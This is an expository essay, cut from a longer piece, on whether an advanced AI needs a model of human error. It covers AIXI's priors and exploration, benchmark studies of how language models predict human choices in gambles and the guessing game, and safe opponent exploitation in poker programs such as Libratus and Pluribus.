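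Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, discusses imperfect opponents. For games such as chess, the equilibrium strategy is minimax, in which each player makes the move that leaves them best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. Hutter shows that an agent that knows its opponent plays minimax will play minimax itself. But minimax is optimal only if both sides play rationally. If an opponent's past moves show limited ability or errors, a player can do better by exploiting the weakness. Hutter writes that classical game theory does not take limited rationality into account, "whereas the AIξ agent should" (AIξ is another name for AIXI).

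This contradicts premise 3, because AIXI is an idealised optimiser that doesn't assume everyone else is one. However, Hutter calls the discussion of games "rather informal", and it doesn't prove how fast AIXI would learn an opponent's weaknesses. In Hutter's account, AIXI loses all its first games and makes many illegal moves, and it needs repeated games because the result of a single one comes too late to be useful. Among people, such a beginner could do a lot of harm while it learned. Hutter's remedy is to show it examples of sensible play, which contain much more information than wins and losses do. Records of human behaviour could serve the same purpose.

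### Computation and priors

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its mixture exactly. A program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but it could not determine when that had happened. Hutter also defines a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that run for at most t steps. The time it needs for each action grows in proportion to t × 2ˡ. Even if l were only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2ˡ would be roughly 10³⁰¹.

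Premise 3 is still false, because it is about what an idealised optimiser would assume, and such an agent has unlimited computation by definition. But the objection weakens the practical conclusion that designers needn't think about human error. A real machine can consider only some hypotheses, so its success with people depends on whether its designers or its training provide good ones. The success of the theory-free neural network on the choices13k gambles suggests that providing them doesn't require a complete theory of people.

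A bad prior is a deeper problem, because unlimited computation doesn't fix it. AIXI's starting weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the choice of programming language. This choice matters little for pure prediction, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

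The main example, the "dogmatic prior", can trap AIXI in any policy a program can compute. It gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence counts against it. The agent will depart from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it.

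Suppose the policy is to offer $1 out of $100 in every ultimatum game, and the reward is the proposer's share of the money. Setting the construction's adjustable threshold at 0.01 makes the agent 99% sure that any other offer will lead to permanent ruin. On the straight-line acceptance curve, offers of $1 earn about 0.02 per game. Because this is above the threshold, the agent will keep offering $1 forever without making any error in reasoning, even though offering half would earn 0.5.

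Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, but a milder version of the problem can arise without it. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but generally not of actions it doesn't take. This does little harm in the guessing game, because Nagel announced every number after each round, whatever a player had chosen. But in the ultimatum game, a proposer sees only the response to the offer it made. An agent that always offered the Kenyan farmers half would never be refused, and might never learn that offering 40% earned slightly more.

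The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that did this would sometimes try an offer of 40%. But exploring has its own risks when people are involved. A refused offer loses one sum of money in the laboratory, but in business it might lose the customer. An agent that started with a reasonable model of humans would need fewer such experiments.

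### Agents that model each other

While the agent learns about people, they also form expectations about it, and those expectations may take into account what the agent expects of them. For Bayesian learners, this leads to the grain-of-truth problem. Each player's prior must give some probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. It is hard to find priors that meet this condition for every player at once when each is working out a best response to the others.

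AIXI fails the test when it meets a copy of itself. Its hypotheses include only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI, so each copy assigns zero probability to the truth about the other. If people's behaviour is computable, AIXI is therefore better prepared for fallible people than for an agent as perfect as itself, which is almost the reverse of premise 3.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a way around this using reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about what a program will do, even when the program consults the oracle. They avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. With such an oracle, one can define a set of strategies that includes the best responses of agents reasoning about that same set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary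 Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to games whose rules the players don't know, provided the players use Thompson sampling. These results show that ideal agents can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but they don't provide a practical method.

The problem is less serious with people, because they don't follow the chain of reasoning very far. If hardly anyone in Nagel's first round went beyond level 2, an agent could model the players' expectations without an oracle.

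Even so, people may change their behaviour when they learn what kind of opponent they face, which would make the agent's past observations a poor guide to what they will do. Alekseenko and colleagues review several studies in which people adjusted to their opponents. In one, 72% of participants said they could predict a game theorist better than a granny, and the same share preferred to play against the game theorist. In another, people who scored high on a cognitive ability test responded better to differences in their opponents' ability. A group that averaged 36 against ordinary players might therefore choose lower numbers against a machine reputed to be brilliant.

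AIXI's hypotheses can include people who learn from the agent's behaviour, because each hypothesis predicts what will happen given everything the agent has done so far. An agent could learn to predict how these people change if the changes follow a pattern, as they did in Nagel's experiment. The same groups played four rounds and saw all the results after each one. The table below averages the four groups and compares the target with two simple forecasts, one in which people repeat their last choices and one in which they go a step beyond that, so that the average falls by a third.

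| Round | Average choice | Target | Forecast if people repeat | Forecast if people take one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 | 24.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 7.1 |

An agent that expected people to repeat their last choices would have guessed too high every time, while one that expected a single step of reasoning would have been within a point of the average target. Individual groups were less regular, and by the fourth round one averaged 3.2 and another 16.7. Zero was not the best choice in any round. Nagel found no sign that most players reasoned more deeply in later rounds. They kept taking about two steps, but from a starting point that fell with each round's average.

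A person who knows that the agent is learning can also mislead it deliberately. Suppose a responder plays ten ultimatum games with the same agent and is willing to accept $20 out of $100 each time. The responder would make $200 by accepting $20 in every game, but $400 if refusing the first two offers persuaded the agent to offer $50 from then on. To the agent, this looks just like a responder who really won't take less than half. AIXI gives some weight to both explanations, but to tell them apart it would have to risk another low offer, ideally in the last game, when the responder has nothing left to gain by bluffing.

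## How well current AI systems predict human choices

AIXI would start with no information about people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about people making decisions. If they learned from it how people really choose, designers wouldn't need to build in a separate model of human error.

### Choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues asked five language models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose in each of 9,831 problems from the choices13k set of gambles. In one version of the test, they told the models to reason in writing first. In that version, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the gamble with the higher average payout, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. The paper's error figures imply that GPT-4o predicted people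 would choose the gamble with the higher average payout in about 97% of the problems, while most people chose that gamble in about 74%.

The predictions were somewhat informative, with a correlation of about 0.61 with what people did. For GPT-4-Turbo, a slightly older model, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices only from 0.60 to 0.64, while it raised the correlation with the payout rule from 0.41 to 0.93. The best description that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo's quick answers was a mixture in which the model sometimes used the odds correctly and sometimes ignored them, which is not how people err.

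The form of the answers slightly exaggerates the gap between the models' predictions and people's choices. When reasoning, each model gave a single answer per problem, in effect predicting that everyone would choose the same gamble. If 60% of people choose that gamble, the prediction is off by 40 percentage points even though it correctly identifies the more popular gamble. GPT-4o's typical error was about that large. However, asking the models for percentages instead only slightly weakened their tendency to follow the payout rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

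People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second test, the models were given a person's choice among several sets of objects and had to infer what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people drew from the same 47 choices, and both were close to the inferences that follow from assuming the chooser was rational. So a model can match people's assumptions about human behaviour and still predict that behaviour badly. A designer who checks whether the model's assumptions seem sensible may therefore miss the error.

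### The guessing game

A player who mispredicts other people's choices can lose the prize in the guessing game, whereas the payoff from a gamble doesn't depend on such predictions. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models from 2024 and 2025 play 16 versions of the game, taken from earlier experiments with people, with prompts that described the opponents. They collected 50 answers from each model in each version. The table shows four of the versions, with the target that the human players' average would have produced.

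| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
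| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models are more sophisticated players than people. The models chose lower numbers than people in most cases, but they differed a lot in how close they came to the target. Claude Sonnet 4's average was within three points of the target in three of the four games. Llama 4 Maverick played close to the equilibrium in three of them and would usually have lost.

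It isn't clear whether the models' choices were attempts to beat people or to imitate them, because the prompt told the models to choose a number in a game with a winner but also said they had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as their opponents. An older Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 34.1 in the second game, which is a good imitation of the students but a poor guess at the target.

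All five models chose numbers about 5 to 16 points higher against angry opponents than against calm ones. In Castagnetti and colleagues' experiment, anger moved real players' first guesses only about 5 points further from the best reply, so most of the models probably overreacted. Paraphrasing the rules also changed the models' choices, raising GPT-4o mini's average in the second game from 22.2 to 33.5 and cutting Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 14.9 to 7.5.

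Newer models are not clearly better at predicting human choices. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, the latest from July 2026, on a wide range of tasks involving human behaviour. In one task, the models played the guessing game against records of real players and could see the averages from earlier rounds. GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, each winning 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, GPT 5.6 Sol 10% and GPT 5.4 8%.

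The paper doesn't give the number of players, so its win rates don't show whether the models played better or worse than people. An average player wins about 17% of games in a group of six but only 5% in a group of 20. GPT 5.4, the newer model and the better reasoner, won 8% of the time, about half as often as GPT-4.1, which won 17%. Over 1,000 test cases, that difference is far too large to be luck.

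One likely reason is that GPT 5.4 tended to give the textbook answer, which is zero. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues asked each model for a first-round number many times and measured how far, on average, its answers would have to move to match the spread of people's answers. The distance was 35.5 for GPT 5.4 and 25.1 for GPT-4.1. For a model that always chose zero, the distance would equal the average human answer, which is usually in the thirties.

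### Individuals and populations

BehaviorBench takes its game data from MobLab, an online platform where students and others play economic games, and its survey data from a public personality test. Most of the benchmark does not test whether a model can win. The table gives the best result any of the 20 models achieved on each of the main tasks about individuals.

| What the model had to predict | Best result |
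|---|---|
| A player's next move, from earlier rounds | Off by 17.7 points out of 100 |
| A player's first move, from moves in other games | Off by 24.8 points out of 100 |
| One of five answers to a personality question, from age, sex, country and similar facts | 32.4% correct |
| The same, from the person's previous answers | 43.1% correct |
| The same, from the person's answers to the related questions | 49.0% correct |
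| A personality score between 10 and 50, from the other four scores | Off by 6.0 points |
| Age, from personality scores | Off by 9.1 years |

Random guessing would get 20% of the five-option questions right, so the models learned something from a person's background and rather more from the person's other answers. Claude Opus 5 predicted individuals best overall. The models did better on economics knowledge, and three of them correctly answered 95.6% of the questions from an international economics contest.

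The models' predictions also varied too little. The highest-ranked general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread (standard deviation) in people's answers, while Centaur, a model trained on human behaviour, reproduced 93%. The effect was most extreme in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player picks either a card that helps the pair or a card that helps only the player. The scores imply that people split about 57 to 43, that the three Claude models always gave one answer, and that the GPT-5 models nearly always gave the other.

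Predictions with too little spread can still be the most accurate ones for individuals. Suppose people's choices follow a bell curve and a model has no information about a particular individual. Its errors will be smallest if it predicts the average every time, which gives no spread. Random draws from the correct curve would reproduce the population perfectly, but the errors about individuals would be about 41% larger. Centaur's results seem to reflect this trade-off, since it ranked second of the 20 models at matching populations and 18th at predicting individuals.

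But an agent that acts on a forecast also needs the spread. In the ultimatum game, suppose the lowest offers that responders will accept are spread evenly between $0 and $50 out of $100, which gives the straight-line acceptance curve described earlier. A proposer that predicted the right average but only 0.53 of the spread would believe that everyone accepts $38, so it would offer that much and expect to keep $62 each time. Nearly a quarter of responders would refuse, and it would earn about $47 on average, compared with $50 for offering half. The lost money is modest, but the agent would badly underestimate how often people refuse. In traffic, the same overconfidence about what a pedestrian will do could cause much more harm.

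The wording of the prompt strongly affected Huang and colleagues' results. Their game prompts told the model that it was a player and asked for its move. When the researchers instead asked each model to state the whole distribution of people's choices, most general-purpose models did better, and in the first-round games they did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's distance from the human distribution fell from 21.3 to 5.4, GPT 5.6 Sol's from 24.9 to 6.5 and Claude Opus 5's from 26.7 to 8.9. Chance variation alone would produce a distance of about 2. The MobLab data were already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but these models were still much better at describing a population's choices than at choosing as one of its members would.

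### Training on human behaviour

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to get human-like predictions by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, which means training it further on more specialised examples. The training data, called Psych-101, contain over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, according to the published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The team wanted one model for all kinds of behaviour, because a theory like prospect theory covers choices but not how people learn, plan or explore.

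*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) describes the training procedure. The model's developers rewrote the experiments as text, with one participant's entire session in each example, and trained the model to predict that person's responses. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones. The resulting model predicted people's responses better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments.

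Much of the criticism of Centaur is about whether its predictions make it a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. They add that it could learn patterns no human shows, such as memories that get easier to recall over time, which a good theory of memory would rule out. Da Pelo and colleagues make a related point with an experiment on how people learn from rewards. Other language models, given only information about how the task works, fit people's choices almost as well as Centaur did.

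An agent that only needs good forecasts could ignore most of these objections, because a forecast can be useful even if the model producing it doesn't work like a human mind. But some of the objections concern the forecasts themselves. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur has a fundamental weakness in understanding instructions, which would matter whenever a new task differs from a familiar one mainly in its instructions. Orr and colleagues also doubt that anyone can judge how Centaur handles unexpected situations without evidence independent of its training.

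The evidence from BehaviorBench is mixed. Centaur, a model trained on human behaviour, missed players' next moves by 23.3 points on average, compared with 27.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model Centaur was built from. But it was worse than Llama at predicting a first move from other games, missing by 29.3 points on average against 26.4. It also won only 4% of its guessing games and answered 37.7% of the economics questions correctly, against Llama's 65.8%. Specialised training on behaviour may have reduced its general ability, which an AGI would need as well as skill at predicting people.

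### Textbook solutions or missing data

There are two main explanations for the gap between models and people. One is that models have read the solutions. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, splits a person's decision into the answer that a standard theory gives and a correction, δ, that comes from limited thinking:

y(human) = y(theory) + δ
y(model) = y(theory)

In Nagel's guessing game, the equilibrium is 0, but people's average guess was 36.7. People deviate from the equilibrium because they have to work the game out with limited memory and attention. Teo argues that a language model avoids those limits because it can retrieve the answer from the textbooks and papers in its training data. In an unfamiliar game, it would have to compute the answer and would make mistakes, but they would be different from the mistakes people make.

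This fits GPT 5.4's guesses and the way reasoning pushed GPT-4o towards the payout rule, but it fits other results badly. Published work shows that zero can't lose in the two-player guessing game, yet the five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested guessed between 19 and 26 on average against first-year students. The textbook answer in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never to cooperate, yet Teo's own review cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The theory can account for some of these results because, where the equilibrium is an implausible description of people, y(theory) can be something else, such as level-k reasoning. But that flexibility makes it hard to say which results would count against the theory.

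Teo modified the idea after later experiments, reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes under 360 combinations of settings. In one game, four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put in a shared pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributors lose 0.6 tokens on each token they put in, so the textbook answer is to give nothing. People begin by giving about half and give less as the rounds go on. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and didn't drop even in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Making the models' answers more random reproduced some of the variation in human choices, but not the way people adjust to each other. Teo now suggests that models retrieve a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game and stick to it.

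The other, simpler explanation is that models learn mostly from what people write, which is a poor record of what they do. Liu and colleagues point out that editors remove mistakes and bad logic from much of it before publication. If this is the problem, training on actual choices should help. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) recount that an early Llama model predicted risky choices poorly at first, but beat traditional psychological models after researchers fine-tuned it on human choices.

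In a broader test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. Fine-tuning improved the models' match with whole populations by 46% to 63%, but it improved predictions about individuals by only 4% to 12%, perhaps because a few facts about someone don't determine most of that person's behaviour.

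Such large gains count against the idea that language models cannot produce δ. Teo would reply that a fine-tuned model is only retrieving examples of human error instead of textbook solutions. That may be true, but it doesn't affect forecast accuracy in familiar situations. It could matter in new ones, where a model that had copied people's errors without having their limits might fail to predict which errors they would make.

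Missing data can't fully explain the gap either, because general-purpose models described human behaviour quite accurately before anyone fine-tuned them for it. Much of the gap seems to come from how the model interprets the task. It searches for a good move when asked to make one, but uses information about people from its training text when asked how people move. An agent could use this by first forecasting the full range of people's choices and then calculating its best response.

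A model may learn some human-like patterns without any data on behaviour. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained a tiny language model only on a million sums of the kind needed to value gambles and delayed payments. They used human choices only afterwards, to test how well the model's internal representation of each gamble could account for them. When probabilities and amounts appeared in the sums as often as they do in real life, the model explained 70.8% of the variation in the choices13k dataset, compared with 21.0% without any training. This suggests that people's choices between gambles come partly from approximate arithmetic, and that a machine that has learned to approximate in a similar way may start out better able to predict them.

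### People facing machines

Nearly all these data show how people behave alone or with other people, but an agent that learned from them would be predicting how people behave with the agent itself. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-person guessing game in which the target was two-thirds of the average guess and the prize was £3. They played once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude.

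The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

The order of play may explain some of the difference, because everyone played against people first and could have thought harder about the game by the time they played against the models. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase is also just short of statistical significance.

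If the shift is real, an agent that relied on the students' games against each other would expect an average of 29 and aim for about 19. The average would instead be 23, which would put the target nearer 15. Half of the students lowered their number when playing against the models, by 18 points on average, while more than a third raised it, by about 7, so the agent couldn't fix its forecasts by subtracting a few points from each one.

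The students were also wrong about their opponents. Both models had chosen 50, so any number below 50, including zero, would have won. The students found this out at the end of the session and might well have played differently against the same models the next day.

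## Competing with people without a model of their errors

Premise 1 of the main argument, that an agent must predict people to reach its goals, is weakest in two-player zero-sum games, where one side wins whatever the other loses. In games of this kind, such as chess, two-player poker and rock-paper-scissors, an agent can protect itself completely without knowing anything about its opponent.

### The minimax guarantee

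Let u(s, t) be what the agent wins on average when it uses strategy s and the opponent uses strategy t. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that:

max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)] = min over t of [max over s of u(s, t)] = v

On the left, the agent commits to a strategy first and the opponent gives the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent has to commit first. If strategies can include choosing moves at random, the two sides are equal, so committing first is not a disadvantage. The value of the game, v, is zero if neither player has a built-in advantage, or if the players take turns having it.

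An equilibrium strategy secures at least v against any opponent. In equilibrium, the opponent can't gain by changing strategy, and since the opponent's gains are the agent's losses, no such change can push the agent below v. This holds even if the opponent reasons badly or isn't trying to win. The Alignment Forum post *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* defends the strategy by assuming a rational opponent, but that assumption is needed only to show that minimax is the best choice, not that it secures v.

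This example scores a win in rock-paper-scissors as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The opponent from the earlier example plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, paper averages 0.25 a round, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25.

| Strategy | Average against the rock-heavy player | Average against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
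| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 1/2, rock 1/3, scissors 1/6 | +0.08 | −0.17 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

Someone who always plays paper will be about 25 points ahead after 100 rounds, but an opponent who notices can erase that lead by playing scissors for 25 rounds. The compromise in the middle row earns less but is also less risky.

An agent must also find a weakness before it can exploit it. Suppose the agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be rock-heavy or perfectly random. Each rock multiplies the odds of "rock-heavy" by 1.5, and each other move multiplies them by 0.75. If 25 of the first 50 moves are rocks, the odds reach about 19 to 1. So the agent needs about 50 rounds to become fairly confident about one simple habit in a game with three moves.

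People who play rock-paper-scissors have habits that their opponents notice. MIT Technology Review's *How to Win at Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2014) reported that the first large-scale measurements of human play had revealed a pattern that opponents could exploit. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had people play 300 rounds against each other and found strong evidence that they exploited their opponents. An agent that plays at random has no pattern for such people to exploit.

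### Exploiting an opponent safely

*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same dilemma in larger games. Equilibrium play is too conservative against opponents of limited rationality, while a best response to an estimated model of the opponent can fail badly if the estimate is wrong. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling) proposed limiting the possible loss with ε-safe strategies, which never fall more than a chosen amount ε below the value of the game. The middle row of the table is ε-safe for ε = 1/6.

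Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that an agent can exploit a weak opponent without risking anything, but only if the opponent makes "gifts". A gift is a strategy that does worse than it could against some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. Ganzfried and Sandholm had first conjectured that risk-free exploitation was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

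Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy breaks even against random play, so an agent can't safely exploit the rock-heavy player. If the rules added a blank move that lost to the other three, an agent playing rock, paper and scissors at random would win a point from every blank. It could then risk that point trying to exploit its opponent.

The method keeps a running credit k, which starts at zero. After each round it adds the average winnings of the agent's strategy against the move the opponent actually made, minus the value of the game:

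k(next) = k + u(s, opponent's move) − v

The agent plays its best response only when doing so could lose it at most k on average. After one blank, k is 1, which is just enough to cover the possible loss from playing paper for one round. If the opponent plays rock, k rises to 2 and the agent can continue. If the opponent plays scissors, k falls to 0 and the agent returns to random play, having lost only what it gained from the blank.

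Gifts are common in poker. In the two-player game, for instance, a player dealt a two and a seven of different suits loses more on average by doing anything other than folding at once. However, Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini get around this by replacing v with the worst result that the agent's own approximate strategy could produce, so the agent never risks more than it already did by playing that strategy.

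These precautions matter because relying on a plausible model of human error can make a player easy to exploit. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) tested strategies designed to beat noisily rational opponents. The strategy computed from an equilibrium between a rational player and a noisy one was highly exploitable when the opponent was perfectly rational. Another method gained less against noisy opponents but was much harder to exploit.

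### Libratus

The strongest evidence that an agent can beat people without modelling their errors comes from poker. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. It learned a basic strategy by self-play on a simplified version of the game, using no human data (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*).

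The self-play algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, starts with random moves. After each simulated hand, it works out how much better or worse every other action would have done, and adds the difference to a running total called that action's regret. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that played rock and lost to paper would add 2 to its regret for scissors, which would have won, and 1 to its regret for paper, which would have tied. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies the algorithm has tried approaches an equilibrium.

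In the later betting rounds, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy during play. Earlier programs had done this by assuming that the opponent followed the same strategy as the program, which an opponent could exploit by doing something else. Brown and Sandholm tested this approach on small versions of poker. It worked very well in one case, but in another it left the program nearly ten times as exploitable as if it had not recalculated. A safer method, which guaranteed that recalculating would not help the opponent whatever strategy it used, made the program less exploitable in every test. These results support part of the main argument, that it can be dangerous to assume an opponent thinks as the agent does. But the safer method replaced that assumption with a worst-case guarantee and needed no theory of how people err.

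Libratus did use some information about its opponents. Each night during its match, it checked which opening bet sizes the professionals had used most and how far these were from the sizes it had prepared for. It then computed equilibrium responses to some of them and added those to its strategy. The bets showed where its strategy had gaps, and the added responses worked against any opponent. One variant of this method assumed that opponents would mostly use a particular bet size, but Libratus used those results only if the opponents actually did so. Brown and Sandholm say that "to a first approximation" the program did not exploit its opponents.

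In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists, who shared a $200,000 prize pool. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that opens each hand). Luck alone would produce a margin at least that large about one time in 5,000. Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

Equilibrium play only ties on average at rock-paper-scissors, but it can win at poker, where many actions lose money against it. Libratus won money from the professionals' mistakes whether or not it could identify them.

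### Pluribus and the effect of losing

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm (2019) introduced Pluribus in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. It played the six-player game and also learned entirely by self-play. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server and would cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, it looked ahead by assuming that each player might continue with any of four strategies: Pluribus's basic strategy, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. This allowed for variety among opponents without estimating how each one played, and Pluribus never adapted its strategy to the people it faced.

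In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 1.5. These results are less decisive than Libratus's. The first is just under two standard errors from zero, although Brown and Sandholm describe it as a very high win rate against such players. Players in the first experiment kept fixed aliases, so the professionals could track each opponent's habits and look for weaknesses over 12 days.

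Poker players use "tilt" for the frustration that makes someone play badly, often after a loss. *Rational AI* (Haaf, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of 10,000 hands to compare how Pluribus and the professionals decided whether to play or fold at the start of a hand. It fits a noisy-rationality model with an added term for risk aversion. The professionals took more risks and chose more randomly after both losses and wins. After a loss, Pluribus became more risk-averse and less random, and folded 8 percentage points more often than after a neutral hand. After a win, it chose somewhat more randomly, but its attitude to risk hardly changed.

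The result for Pluribus is unlikely to be a reaction to losing, since the program had a fixed strategy and every player's chips were reset before each hand. The method may instead be detecting an effect of seat position, which moves by one place each hand and affects both the chance of losing that hand and how many starting hands are worth folding in the next. Haaf and colleagues tried to allow for this, but their model for predicting who would win a hand was right only 58% of the time. If the analysis finds a spurious shift in the program, the shift in the people may be partly spurious too. Better evidence that people react to losing comes from a study that Haaf and colleagues cite, in which experienced online players entered more hands after a big loss than after a big win.

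If the professionals did go on tilt, Pluribus could profit from their looser play but would not have adjusted its own play to exploit it. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for not making such adjustments. Switching to an exploitative strategy usually makes a program exploitable, and outside small games, the existing methods needed too many hands to match people's skill at reading opponents.

### Language models at the card table

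Libratus and Pluribus were specialised programs, while an AGI would have to cope with games nobody had prepared it for. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that invents two-player zero-sum card games with betting. In 50 selected games, 12 language models played more than 40,000 matches against each other. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were added in September 2026.

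The researchers had ten of the models play against an equilibrium strategy in the 27 games they could solve exactly. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal action in 99.1% of the decisions that could be scored.

However, a player can break even against an equilibrium player without playing an equilibrium strategy, just as someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against a random opponent. The strongest models almost always gave the same answer in the same situation, whereas an equilibrium player would sometimes randomise. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from this predictability. But their calculation assumes the model otherwise plays at equilibrium, so an opponent who could exploit the model's whole pattern of play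 might gain more.

Another test measured how much it helps to know the opponent's strategy. Language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other models played against these strategies with or without reading them first. Reading them added 0.72 chips a game, as much as GPT-6 Astra's lead over the average of the 12 models. In the five games where the researchers could calculate the best possible response, they scored play from 0% for the worst response to 100% for the best. Reading the strategies raised GPT-5.4 from 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 71% to essentially 100%.

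So the models could exploit an opponent almost perfectly once they had an accurate description, but they had more trouble working out the description for themselves. Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. More reasoning about hidden cards went with better results in games where hidden cards mattered most, as did more planning in games that rewarded planning. More reasoning about the opponent did not go with better results, even in games where the best move depended heavily on who the opponent was.

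This may be because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little to learn from. An agent that had played the same person for a month would have far more to reason about. The study also used programs and other models as opponents, so it doesn't show whether knowledge of typical human errors would have helped.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof that equilibrium play is safe assumes a single opponent whose gains are exactly the agent's losses. With two opponents, one's mistake can hurt the agent and help the other, or the two can team up against the agent. In the guessing game, choosing zero can't lose against one opponent but usually loses in a larger group.

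Games with more players may also have many equilibria. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. For three sellers on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 o'clock is an equilibrium, and so are 1, 5 and 9 and 2, 6 and 10. If each seller follows a different equilibrium, they can end up at 12, 5 and 10, with two of them only two hours apart. To do better, a seller would have to predict which equilibrium the others had in mind.

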